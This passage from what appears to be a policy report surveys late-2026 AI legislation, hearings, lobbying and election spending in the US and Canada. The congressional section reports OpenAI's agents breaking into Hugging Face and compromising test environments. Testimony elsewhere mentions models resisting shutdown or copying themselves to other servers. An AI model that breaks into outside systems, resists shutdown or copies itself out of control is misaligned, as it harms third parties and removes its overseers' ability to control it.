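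Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Obernolte has said he wants a law that makes clear which subjects only the federal government may regulate, and a federal floor would make that much less clear. In September he hoped for a hearing in November and a House vote in December, but there is no public sign of either. H.R. 9925 will lapse when the current Congress ends, so he and Trahan may each introduce a version in the next one.

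Representatives Sara Jacobs (Democrat, California), Celeste Maloy (Republican, Utah) and Don Beyer (Democrat, Virginia) released a separate outline for AI safety legislation on the same day as Trahan's summary (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). The outline itself cannot displace state law, and the effect on the states would depend on the wording of any bill that followed.

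Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill among members of Congress. The draft would override some state laws in the same three areas as the FRONTIER Act, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). It would let the government stop a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington, which would protect labs more than the FRONTIER Act's provisional orders would.

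### What would survive of the state laws

The table shows the likely effect of each version on SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The last column is the least certain because Trahan has published only a summary.

| State provision | June draft | FRONTIER Act as introduced | Trahan's November version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published frameworks and model reports (all three) | Displaced | Displaced | Survive where more protective |
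| Incident reports (all three) | Probably displaced | Displaced | Survive where more protective |
| Yearly audits (SB 315) | Displaced | Displaced by a similar federal audit | Survive where more protective |
| Whistleblower protection (SB 53 and SB 315) | Displaced, by the sponsor's account | Survives | Probably survives |
| Registration with a state office (RAISE Act) | Probably displaced | Unclear | Probably survives |

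Whistleblower protection would survive under the FRONTIER Act because section 9(b) does not mention it. But the bill has no whistleblower clause of its own, so protection would still depend heavily on where an employee worked.

New York's registration rule is harder to classify. Section 9(b) covers a requirement to register in connection with developing a model if the requirement relates to reducing catastrophic risk. New York could argue that its registration statement mainly lists a company's owners, offices and contacts. The state office that receives the statements could remain either way, but it would lose most of its work if labs no longer had to send it incident reports and risk summaries.

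A floor would also lead to disputes, because a state law can be stronger in one respect and weaker in another. California's 15-day deadline is weaker than the federal 72 hours, so labs would have to follow the federal deadline. Illinois's audit covers more of a company's duties than the federal one but gives the auditor less explicit access to staff. New York can seek up to US$3 million for a repeat violation, while the federal penalty would be US$1 million but could accumulate daily. If judges compared each provision separately, a lab could have to follow the stricter provisions of every law. If they compared whole statutes, a state could lose a strong provision because the rest of its law was weak.

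### The case for one national rule

Supporters of a single rule argue that complying with different state laws is expensive. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, warned that "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" could make the United States fall behind China. The best-known figure comes from Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies. In November 2025 he estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about US$600 billion through 2035.

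About US$561 billion of this, or 94 per cent, is extra tax revenue that Wagener expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends mainly on how much state laws slow adoption and how much AI raises productivity, and CCIA supplied its own assumptions about both. It also covers state AI laws in general. CCIA counted 131 enacted in 2025 alone, most of them unrelated to frontier safety.

The estimate is therefore a poor guide to the cost of the three frontier laws. Their main duties apply to a handful of very large companies, and they share most of their definitions, so a lab can write one framework for all three. It still has to track different deadlines, register in New York and pay for an audit in Illinois. Those costs are small for a company with billions in revenue, but they could become significant if 20 more states wrote conflicting rules.

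The second argument is that "risks created by AI don't stop at state lines," as Obernolte and Trahan wrote in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. This is a good reason for a federal minimum, because people in a state without a frontier law face the same dangers as Californians. It is a weaker reason to bar states from setting stricter rules, since a stricter rule in California can make a model safer for everyone who uses it.

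Supporters of a ceiling can reply that California's legislators would then set policy for Texans, who cannot vote them out. The Supreme Court has tolerated this to some extent. In 2023 it let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, even though nearly all the pork sold there comes from pigs raised in other states. Congress could still decide that AI is too important for one state to have so much influence over it.

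Federal officials also have expertise that states lack and could not easily reproduce. They can use classified intelligence about foreign hackers and weapons, and CAISI has tested dozens of models. Obernolte wants CAISI to develop tools that specialized regulators, such as the Food and Drug Administration, could apply. But states can use federal work without giving up their powers, as SB 53 does by allowing companies to follow an equivalent federal standard. A federal office can also lose its staff or its independence when an administration changes, and under a ceiling the states could not step in.

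The case for a ceiling also depends on Congress passing good rules and keeping them current, and its record so far is poor. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that AI legislation cannot be rushed, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The White House has been sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Obernolte himself says any substantial law will need 60 votes in the Senate. The same obstacles would make it hard to strengthen a federal law that proved too weak.

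Some legislators may still accept a ceiling in exchange for any federal rules at all. The FRONTIER Act offers more in return than the 2025 moratorium did, including reports of near misses and a power, which no state law provides, to stop dangerous models. Even without Trahan's floor, Congress could make the trade safer by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement took effect and by restoring the June draft's three-year limit.

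## Hearings, inquiries and committee studies

Legislators can put pressure on a lab without passing a bill. They can question ministers and executives in public, demand documents, publish what they find and set the budgets of the agencies that test AI models. These powers matter most where the law requires little disclosure, for example of a failed internal test that injures nobody. So far, legislators in both countries have mostly asked for information about frontier labs and seldom tried to compel it.

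### What a committee can demand

A committee usually starts by inviting a witness or writing a letter. A company can refuse either request without breaking the law, even if the letter sets a deadline. To compel an answer, a committee in Congress issues a subpoena, while a Canadian committee issues a summons to a witness or an order for documents.

| | US congressional subpoena | Canadian committee summons |
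|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The committee, or its chair where the rules allow | The committee, by majority vote |
| Cabinet members | Congress can subpoena them, though presidents often resist | A committee can only invite ministers who sit in Parliament |
| If a witness refuses | Prosecution for contempt, with up to a year in jail, or a civil lawsuit | The committee reports the refusal to its chamber, which can reprimand the witness or, in theory, imprison them |
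| Self-incrimination | The witness can refuse to answer | The witness must answer, but courts cannot use the answers against them |
| An executive who stays abroad | Hard to enforce against a foreign citizen | No practical force until the executive enters the country |

In the United States, prosecuting someone for contempt of Congress depends on the Justice Department, which answers to the president. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, spent four months in prison in 2024 for defying a House subpoena, but an administration that sided with a lab could decline to prosecute the lab's executives. The minority party generally cannot issue subpoenas on its own, so Democrats in Congress have had to rely on requests since January 2025.

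Congress can compel evidence from more of the labs than Parliament can, because most of them are American. It could subpoena OpenAI's chief executive in San Francisco, or demand Google DeepMind's records from Alphabet in California even though DeepMind's chief executive works in London. A Canadian committee could compel Cohere's executives in Toronto to appear. It could compel an American lab's staff to appear only if they work in Canada, and they may know little about decisions made in California. In 2019 the House of Commons ethics committee summoned Mark Zuckerberg and Sheryl Sandberg of Facebook. Neither came, and the committee voted to summon them again if they entered Canada.

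Both legislatures also approve government spending. Congress could, for instance, give CAISI more money on the condition that it publishes its test results. Canadian MPs can reduce or reject a department's spending request but cannot increase it. Control over spending affects public agencies directly, but it affects a lab only if the lab wants government money or contracts.

### The Commons ethics committee's study

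On September 17, 2025, the ethics committee agreed to study the challenges of AI and how to regulate it. Early in 2026, it heard from several people who believe labs are racing to build systems more capable than humans without knowing how to control them.

On January 26, Wyatt Tessari L'Allié of AI Governance and Safety Canada told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics that cabinet should make advanced AI a top priority, lead talks towards an international treaty, prepare the country for job losses and cyberattacks, and hold public hearings across Canada (*Evidence, Number 024*, 2026). He was wary of detailed new regulation, because a law that took five years to pass would arrive after the technology had changed. He preferred giving existing regulators more resources and passing simple rules, such as a ban on deepfakes. He also wanted to prohibit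 some capabilities, including a model's ability to resist being shut off or to copy itself to other servers.

Three more witnesses testified a week later, according to the committee's *Evidence, Number 025* (2026). David Krueger, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, called for countries to slow or pause AI development together, which he said they could do by getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, wanted superintelligence prohibited until scientists broadly agreed it would be safe and the public supported it. He also asked Parliament to clarify liability, so that users would be responsible for AI systems they meaningfully control and would share responsibility with developers and operators where that control was inadequate.

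Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, proposed that companies put chatbots through something like a clinical trial before selling them in Canada. He expected that American labs would threaten to leave but would stay, as he said OpenAI had done in the European Union.

Krueger testified that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. If he is right, a law requiring proof of safety, as Tegmark proposed, would ban the most capable models until the science improved. A law that only required companies to run certain tests would be workable now, but it would let through any danger the tests missed. Conservative MP Michael Barrett asked Tessari L'Allié how to avoid policies driven by fear, and suggested that Parliament might first address harms already happening, such as chatbots encouraging suicide.

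AI minister Evan Solomon appeared before the committee on February 5, after what Bloc Québécois MP Luc Thériault counted as 10 requests (*Evidence, Number 026*, 2026). Thériault asked what Solomon would do about superintelligence. Solomon replied that leading researchers disagreed about it, and pointed to the Canadian AI Safety Institute and planned privacy legislation. Thériault objected that the researchers disagreed about how much time was left, not about whether there was a risk, and asked whether Solomon would recommend a pause. The chair, short of time, asked for almost a one-word answer. Solomon did not say yes or no, but mentioned the C$50 million for the institute.

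MPs learned more about the government's own conduct. Solomon confirmed that officials had used AI to help analyze about 11,300 public responses to the consultation on the national strategy. He said the analysis took eight days instead of eight months. He did not answer directly when Conservative MP Michael Cooper asked whether the government had known that C$240 million meant for Cohere would go to CoreWeave, an American data centre company. Each MP had only five or six minutes for both questions and answers, so a long reply could leave no time for a follow-up.

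The study has since slowed. Its chair, Conservative MP John Brassard, blamed competing priorities and parliamentary gamesmanship, according to The Wire Report's *AI, access to information studies delayed by other priorities at ETHI*. As of early December 2026, the committee does not appear to have published a final report. A Commons committee can require the government to respond to a report within 120 days, so the delay means ministers have not had to formally answer the witnesses' proposals.

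There is no sign that a lab changed its practices because of the study, and no bill on frontier models followed. The government introduced Bill C-34 four months after Solomon testified, but the Tumbler Ridge shooting and the earlier online harms bill explain its contents better than these hearings do.

### The Senate social affairs committee's study

On October 2, 2025, Canada's Senate authorized its Standing Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology to study AI. By May 8, 2026, the committee had held six meetings, heard 29 witnesses and received 28 written submissions. In an interim report in June 2026, it called on the government to "urgently develop and implement a comprehensive legal framework" for AI, including testing before deployment and an independent regulator. The committee stressed that Bill C-34 is not such a framework.

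The committee also wanted the law to follow the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to delay action against serious or irreversible harm. A regulator could then act before anyone had proved that a model could cause a catastrophe, but the principle does not specify how much risk the regulator should accept.

The witnesses included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible and who both warn about its dangers. No witness came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Cohere, and none of those companies is on the list of written submissions. The report is therefore useful on researchers' fears and proposals, but it contains no new evidence from inside a frontier lab. The committee could fill part of that gap by using its power to summon Cohere.

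Solomon also appeared before the whole Senate on April 14. Each senator had 10 minutes for questions and answers (Senate of Canada, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The social affairs committee planned to question him about the national strategy after its release and to study emergency planning for superintelligence.

The committee's final report is due by December 31, 2026, and had not appeared publicly by early December. The government has not adopted the recommendation on testing. The committee may have more influence over Bill C-34. If the Commons approves the bill, it must still pass the Senate, where senators could propose amendments based on what they learned.

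### Congressional hearings from 2023 to 2025

OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in May 2023 that the government should license the most capable AI models. Two years later, he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous". The hearings put this change of position on the public record.

The subcommittee's leaders, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, took up Altman's first suggestion. In September 2023 they published an outline for a federal licensing body, and in 2025 they introduced their weaker bill on mandatory testing. Neither proposal has become law.

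Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine closed forums with executives and other experts in late 2023. His bipartisan working group's 2024 report recommended at least US$32 billion in federal spending on AI, including on safeguards. Congress did little to follow up, according to Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*. Executives may speak more freely in private, but the public could not compare what they said with what their companies later did.

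Former employees have sometimes revealed more than executives have. William Saunders, who had worked at OpenAI, told the Judiciary subcommittee in September 2024 that for long periods hundreds of engineers could have bypassed the company's controls and stolen GPT-4. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced his whistleblower bill eight months later, partly in response to the labs' restrictive agreements with staff.

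Letters from legislators have had modest results. In July 2024 five US senators asked OpenAI about its safety promises and its treatment of departing staff. Within two weeks Altman reaffirmed the company's pledge of computing power for safety work and said it had voided its non-disparagement terms. OpenAI had voided them in May, before the senators wrote, so the senators got public confirmation of the change but did not cause it.

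The clearest link between a hearing, a company's conduct and a bill came in September 2025. Parents told another Judiciary subcommittee, chaired by Hawley, about teenagers who had died by suicide after using chatbots. OpenAI announced new protections for teenagers the same day, though the hearing was probably only one cause, since the bereaved families' lawsuits were also putting pressure on the company. The next month, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbots to disclose that they are not human. The bill does not appear to have become law.

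### Congress and the Hugging Face attack

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, asked the company for its internal incident logs by August 24. OpenAI provided only some of them, a week late, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026). Casar replied that letting "hand-picked investigators" from METR and Redwood Research spend six supervised days at the company was no substitute for publishing the records. As a member of the minority party, he could not subpoena the rest.

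Hawley, a Republican, had more leverage because he chairs the Senate's subcommittee on disaster management. He opened an investigation on September 9 with a letter to Altman containing 16 questions, and asked for answers and documents by October 1, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. He asked why OpenAI had kept testing after it saw signs of rogue behaviour. He also asked for every incident since the company's founding in which its agents had compromised a test environment or an outside system. A full answer to that question would reveal near misses that no state law requires OpenAI to report.

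Hawley called the decision to continue testing "reckless" and cited the METR and Redwood review as evidence that OpenAI knew what its agents were doing. But MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) points out that the review did not determine when the company found out. OpenAI's own account of the June 27 alert, after which the test continued, is stronger evidence for his claim. Hawley also objected that the reviewers could not query the internal model behind 95 per cent of the attack activity and that OpenAI had redacted many details about it.

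Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, separately asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information they could use to assess its models. Boston 25 News reported that a company spokesperson responded to both senators' inquiries by citing OpenAI's completed investigation and published report.

As of early December, there is no public sign that Hawley received full answers, issued a subpoena or published findings. His investigation is still open, but he will lose the chair when Democrats take control of the Senate in January, and a new chair could continue it or drop it. Mother Jones considers the inquiry a mild concession to public opposition to the industry. That may turn out to be right, although Hawley's questions are good.

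OpenAI changed some practices during this period, but Hawley's letter is not an obvious cause. The company had announced its first pause in training three weeks before he wrote, and it linked its November agreements with outside evaluators to the White House Accord. Casar agreed to sponsor the House version of a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders announced in September. The bill would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal regulator had set safety rules.

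In a September 15 letter, ten House members from both parties urged Speaker Mike Johnson and Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries to advance legislation on AI oversight, security and transparency, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*. They argued that Congress could not rely on "self-selected public reporting" by AI companies.

Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'* reports that Johnson had said two days earlier Congress was "obviously less qualified" than AI developers to write the rules. The House then left for its election recess a day early because Johnson cancelled a day of votes, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*.

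### The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus

Six of the ten signatories later joined the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which launched on November 19. Its co-chairs are Republican Nathaniel Moran of Texas and Democrats George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, who led the September letter. Seven of the other 26 founding members are Republicans. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, considers this notable because the White House opposes regulating AI.

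The congressional AI caucus launched by Representatives Whitesides, Moran and Beyer plans to have developers, technical experts and officials brief members and their staff after a serious incident. It will also draft its own proposals and endorse existing bipartisan bills, according to the Office of Representative George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026).

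A caucus is a voluntary group of members. It cannot approve bills or issue subpoenas, so a lab that declined to attend a briefing would face no legal penalty. The caucus could still help members who do not sit on the committees that handle AI, since they would otherwise have little access to technical advice.

Its members also disagree widely about what to do. Casar wants to pause advanced AI, while Jay Obernolte wants a national law that limits what states can do. A bill that satisfied both could attract many votes, but it would probably have to be narrow.

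### Promised investigations and the select committee

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, and many have promised investigations. Lau and colleagues report that the promises cover AI companies, chip exports, data centres and surveillance, among other subjects. When an X user suggested televised trials of technology executives, Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts joked that Congress would have to "plant new forests" to print its subpoenas. Schumer has said Democrats will investigate both Nvidia's leadership and the Trump administration, after the president pressed the company's board to reinstate its chief executive.

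These are only promises for now, because the incoming chairs cannot issue subpoenas until they take over their committees. Committees also have limited staff, so a long investigation of Nvidia could delay an investigation of the labs. Democrats and outside groups have signalled that they want to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents, which would most directly continue Hawley's and Casar's requests.

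Some Democrats have considered creating a select committee on AI, a special panel that the House can set up by resolution, with its own staff and subpoena power. It could question a lab about cyberattacks, biological weapons and chatbot safety in one investigation, instead of leaving each subject to a different committee. Jeffries, who is expected to become speaker, declined in October to rule out such a panel. Some incoming committee leaders lobbied against it in November to protect their own jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report cited by Lau and colleagues.

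Those leaders are defending their own influence, but their argument is also reasonable. A select committee could investigate a lab, but unless the House gave it power over legislation, it would have to leave any bill to the existing committees. This arrangement can work if the committees cooperate. For example, the leaders of the House select committee on China wrote the 2024 bill that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban, and the Energy and Commerce Committee approved it within days of its introduction.

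In the Senate, Van Hollen backed a joint committee on AI, which would include members of both chambers and need the approval of both. He lost the Democratic leadership election to Schumer on December 1, and Schumer has not said whether he supports the idea.

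## Why AI bills pass or fail

Some AI bills have failed despite broad support among legislators, and others have passed over the industry's objections. The outcome can depend on who controls the legislative calendar, whether a governor or president objects, lobbying, election money, public opinion, technical knowledge and sudden disasters. Comparing bills helps separate these causes, but there are too few bills to prove much.

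### Utah's HB 286

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah who once worked in sales at Google, introduced HB 286 in January 2026. Most of its duties would have applied to companies above roughly the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's (Utah Legislature, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments*, 2026). Those companies would have had to publish and follow a safety plan, and publish summaries of their risk assessments before releasing a new model. A company whose chatbot had at least a million monthly users and was likely to attract minors would also have needed a child protection plan.

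HB 286 was stricter than SB 53 on incident reporting. Large developers would have had 15 days to report any unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, even if nobody was hurt. They would also have had to report a loss of control that materially increased catastrophic risk. The whistleblower provisions would have covered all of a frontier developer's employees.

A Utah House committee approved the bill 8 to 0 on January 27, with two members not voting (Utah House of Representatives, 2026). On February 5 the House "circled" the bill, or put it on hold (FastDemocracy, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments*). Axios reported on February 15 that White House officials had spent the previous two weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill, without suggesting changes that would satisfy them. In a letter of February 12, they called it "unfixable" and gave no legal reason. The president's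 December order had implied that it would spare state child safety laws (Mintz, 2026).

The bill never left the House, and the full House never voted on it. It went back to the rules committee on March 3, according to the advocacy group Better Utah, and moved to the file of bills not passed on March 6, according to BillTrack50. These records contradict Broadband Breakfast's report that the bill died in the Senate.

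The legislative record puts the hold on the Utah bill a week before the White House's letter, although UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) places the letter a few days before the hold. The letter therefore can't have caused the hold, though the earlier calls might have. The letter may have discouraged House leaders from lifting the hold.

House Speaker Mike Schultz said he understood the administration's concerns about states legislating on national security, and promised further study (Cabrera 2026, *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations*). Republican leaders also worried that rules on AI development would drive companies abroad. Fiefia answered that the bill only asked companies to explain how they would keep people safe and to report incidents. His answer is persuasive as a reading of the bill's text,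 which put its duties on companies and excluded lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk.

Another of Fiefia's bills, HB 438, shows why the letter may not explain everything. It would have regulated companion chatbots, and Schultz said the House would "for sure" move it forward. The House passed it with 68 votes in favour, according to FastDemocracy, but BillTrack50 lists it among the bills not passed on March 6. Utah's regular session lasts only 45 days, so a short delay can prevent a bill from passing even when the speaker supports it.

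On June 23 Fiefia beat a sitting state senator, Dan McCay, in the Republican primary by 69.5 per cent to 30.5. He is now senator-elect and has said he will keep working on AI. Defying the White House evidently did not ruin his career, but whether it helped him is unclear, since voters may have preferred him for other reasons.

### Executives and legislative leaders

Legislative support does not explain why HB 286 failed while similar bills passed. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53, Governor Hochul insisted on a weaker version of the RAISE Act, and Governor Pritzker signed SB 315. All four bills had passed their legislatures. HB 286 never reached Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, who had argued that states should protect children from AI.

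Stopping a bill before a vote also spares legislators from opposing something popular. In his announcement of HB 286, Fiefia claimed that 90 per cent of Utah voters supported the bill (Utah Policy, *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*). The figure comes from the bill's sponsor, but even much lower support would have made a recorded "no" awkward.

The White House does not always prevail on AI legislation. Senate Republicans broke with their House colleagues when the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws, and President Trump failed to get a similar ban into the defence bill that autumn. A White House letter had a better chance of working in Utah, where it only had to persuade a few Republican leaders to leave a bill on hold.

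### Election money on each side

Most AI election money in 2026 went through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future and Public First each ran a network with separate arms for Democrats and Republicans. The figures below come mainly from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* and *Public First*, which compile federal filings, and from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The Anthropic figure comes from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

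| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | One light federal framework in place of stricter state rules | Stronger oversight of AI |
| Largest known donors | Venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, US$50 million; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, US$25 million | Anthropic, about US$40 million |
| Spending for or against candidates in federal filings | US$37.3 million in 50 races, as of late November | US$23.3 million in 14 races, as of late October |
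| Total reported after the election | At least US$54 million | More than US$63 million, by its own count |
| Backed candidates who won seats in Congress | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called | 10 of 17 |

The filings give lower totals partly because they count only spending for or against candidates for federal office. They leave out spending on state races, such as the more than US$2 million Leading the Future spent supporting Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect. They also leave out transfers, such as the US$3 million that, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, Public First gave to a committee supporting Scott Wiener. Public First's parent group is a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors, so outsiders cannot fully check its total. Leading the Future has a similar affiliate.

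The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, the New York assemblymember who sponsored the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in Manhattan. Public First's Democratic arm spent US$15.03 million supporting him, or 81 per cent of its candidate spending, according to filings in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). Leading the Future spent US$8.2 million opposing him. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June to Micah Lasher, who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act.

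The most Leading the Future spent supporting any candidate was US$5.2 million, for Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina who lost in November. Guardrails Alliance, a smaller group backed by technology workers, spent more than US$1 million against each of two candidates who also lost, Representative Jimmy Gomez of California and Aaron Flint, a Republican in Montana.

### What the results say about money

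Leading the Future's candidates won 85 per cent of their races and Public First's won 59 per cent. These rates are weak evidence of which network spent better, because a group can get a high win rate by supporting people who would have won anyway. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* gives the example of two Texas Republicans, Chris Gober and Jessica Steinmann, on whom Leading the Future's Republican arm spent about US$1.26 million. Both avoided a run-off by winning more than half the vote in their first-round primaries.

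The two networks also spent most of their money before the general election. They put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general-election races, according to an Intercept analysis summarized in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). The analysis came out five days before the vote, so it doesn't include any last-minute spending.

Even Bores's defeat is hard to attribute to the campaign against him. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Lasher was already expected to win and had US$10 million in help from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Nathan Calvin of Encode argues that the attacks helped Bores, who had been polling in single digits before they began (Axios, *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). Encode favours AI regulation, so Calvin has a reason to call the attacks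 a failure. Lasher also promised to pursue much the same AI agenda as Bores, so Leading the Future did not get an opponent of regulation.

Winning candidates backed by Leading the Future did not always agree with its donors. Donalds endorsed state AI rules that the donors oppose. Representative Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's main beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails".

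Spending might still work by frightening legislators who were never targets. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that both networks were partly sending a signal to other politicians. Election results would not show whether a legislator had quietly decided not to sponsor a bill. A better test would compare how funded and unfunded members from similar districts vote in the new Congress, accounting for what they said about AI before the spending.

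### What lobbying records reveal

American companies that lobby Congress or federal agencies file quarterly reports listing their spending, the issues and bills they discussed, and the chambers or agencies they contacted. OpenAI reported spending US$1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from US$260,000 in 2023. Companies do not have to name the officials they met or say what they asked for, so a lab that lobbied to strengthen a bill and one that lobbied to defeat it could file nearly identical reports.

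Canada's registry is better at showing who met whom. Lobbyists must file monthly reports of conversations they arrange with ministers, MPs, senators and senior officials, giving the date, the subject and the official's name. They do not report what they spent. They also generally do not have to report a policy meeting if the minister requested it, so the registry can miss some of the most important contacts.

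Neither registry can show whether lobbying worked. Results in the states suggest that lobbying changes bills more easily than it stops them. TechNet criticized the audits in Illinois's SB 315, but the House passed the bill 110 to 0. New York's RAISE Act became law in a weaker form after industry pressure.

### What voters said

Two-thirds of American voters in the November election thought AI would do society more harm than good, according to an NBC exit poll cited by NDTV Profit. In the same poll, 56 per cent called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their choice of candidate, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

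The 56 per cent figure is weak evidence of what voters want from frontier labs. The question combined AI with data centres, so the figure includes people angry about electricity bills as well as people worried about rogue models. People also tend to rate an issue as more important when a pollster names it. Earlier in the year, Blue Rose Research found that AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue but still ranked 29th of 39, Rogelberg reports.

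Public concern may make it safer for legislators to support AI rules. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, predicted after the election that legislators would fear voters on this issue more than they feared AI money. But Congress was failing to act even when concern was already high. In a Pew survey cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026), 58 per cent of adults worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI.

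### What the new majorities can do

Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of 100 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. From January they will decide which bills get a vote in both chambers. They can block a federal law that overrides state rules by declining to pass it.

Even if every Democrat supported an AI bill, it would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end debate. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and, if every House member voted, up to 31 Republican representatives. After the election, Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, correctly cited the 60-vote requirement and urged supporters of regulation to build a broad coalition. His group benefits from the rule.

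Democrats could attach a modest measure, such as incident reporting, to the annual defence bill or a spending bill, which Trump would be more reluctant to veto. Republicans could demand limits on state laws in return. The Senate majority can also delay the president's nominees until an agency answers questions about, for example, the unpublished testing framework.

States may move faster. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and full control of six more state governments. A frontier bill in one of those states would be less vulnerable to pressure from a Republican White House than HB 286 was. A Democratic governor could still stop it, as happened with SB 1047.

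### The reasons legislators give

Legislators who want to act usually cite dangers that the industry acknowledges. Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, said in his victory speech that technology leaders were building bunkers while warning that their creations could cause human extinction. Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, whom Public First supported, promised to demand transparency and technical standards. Fiefia based his case for HB 286 on a teenager's suicide, which is easier to explain to colleagues than a hypothetical catastrophe.

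Those who want to wait often cite competition. Representative Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat who received help from Leading the Future, said he was concerned about AI but wanted federal law to preserve "American innovation and competitiveness". In Canada, AI minister Evan Solomon has also emphasized AI's economic benefits more than regulating it.

These concerns could justify exempting small companies or setting deadlines for regulators, but they do not justify letting a large lab conceal a loss of control. Uncertainty about the technology is a better reason to delay detailed safety standards, but a poor reason to delay incident reports, which would help legislators learn what the standards should cover.

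### Expertise and disasters

A legislature can require disclosure without employing people who can test a model, which may be one reason states have mostly passed disclosure laws. The Utah Legislature's *Fiscal Note H.B. 286* (2026) estimated that the bill as introduced would cost US$208,000 a year plus US$54,800 at the start. That might pay for one or two people to handle reports, but not for a team that could check a lab's tests of whether its models could help make biological weapons.

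States save effort by copying each other. HB 286, for example, borrowed much of California's wording. Congress closed its technology assessment office in 1995 and has not replaced it. It will gain some experience with AI legislation in January, when Wiener and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, take seats in the House.

A disaster can change what goes into a bill. Canada's Online Harms Act of 2024 did not cover private chatbot conversations, but Bill C-34, introduced four months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, does. Still, a disaster is neither necessary nor sufficient for a law to pass. Illinois enacted SB 315 five days before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Congress had still passed no comprehensive AI law almost five months after the break-in.

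### Why Canada is different

A Canadian prime minister cannot veto a bill but has more control than a US president over which bills advance. Government business takes up most of the House of Commons' time, while bills from members outside cabinet share about an hour a day, in an order set largely by lottery. A bill that spends new public money also needs cabinet's consent, so those members cannot create a funded AI regulator on their own.

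Cabinet has used this power to support Bill C-34. The November 2026 budget proposed C$176.3 million over five years for a commission to oversee C-34 and a privacy bill, C-36, according to Gowling WLG's *Investing In Intelligence* (2026). The budget proposed no successor to AIDA. Because cabinet is uninterested, supporters of a frontier law have no realistic way to get one through the Commons.

Even a government's own bills can run out of time. Prorogation ends them, as it did AIDA, although the House can vote to revive a bill at the stage it had reached. An election ends them for good, and the next government must introduce them again.

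Trade pressure can stop a measure that has already passed. In June 2025 Canada dropped its digital services tax, which fell mainly on large American technology companies, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. The North American trade agreement that took effect in 2020 also limits when governments can demand source code as a condition of selling software. It exempts specific investigations and inspections, so Canada could probably examine a particular model more easily than it could require every lab to hand over its code.

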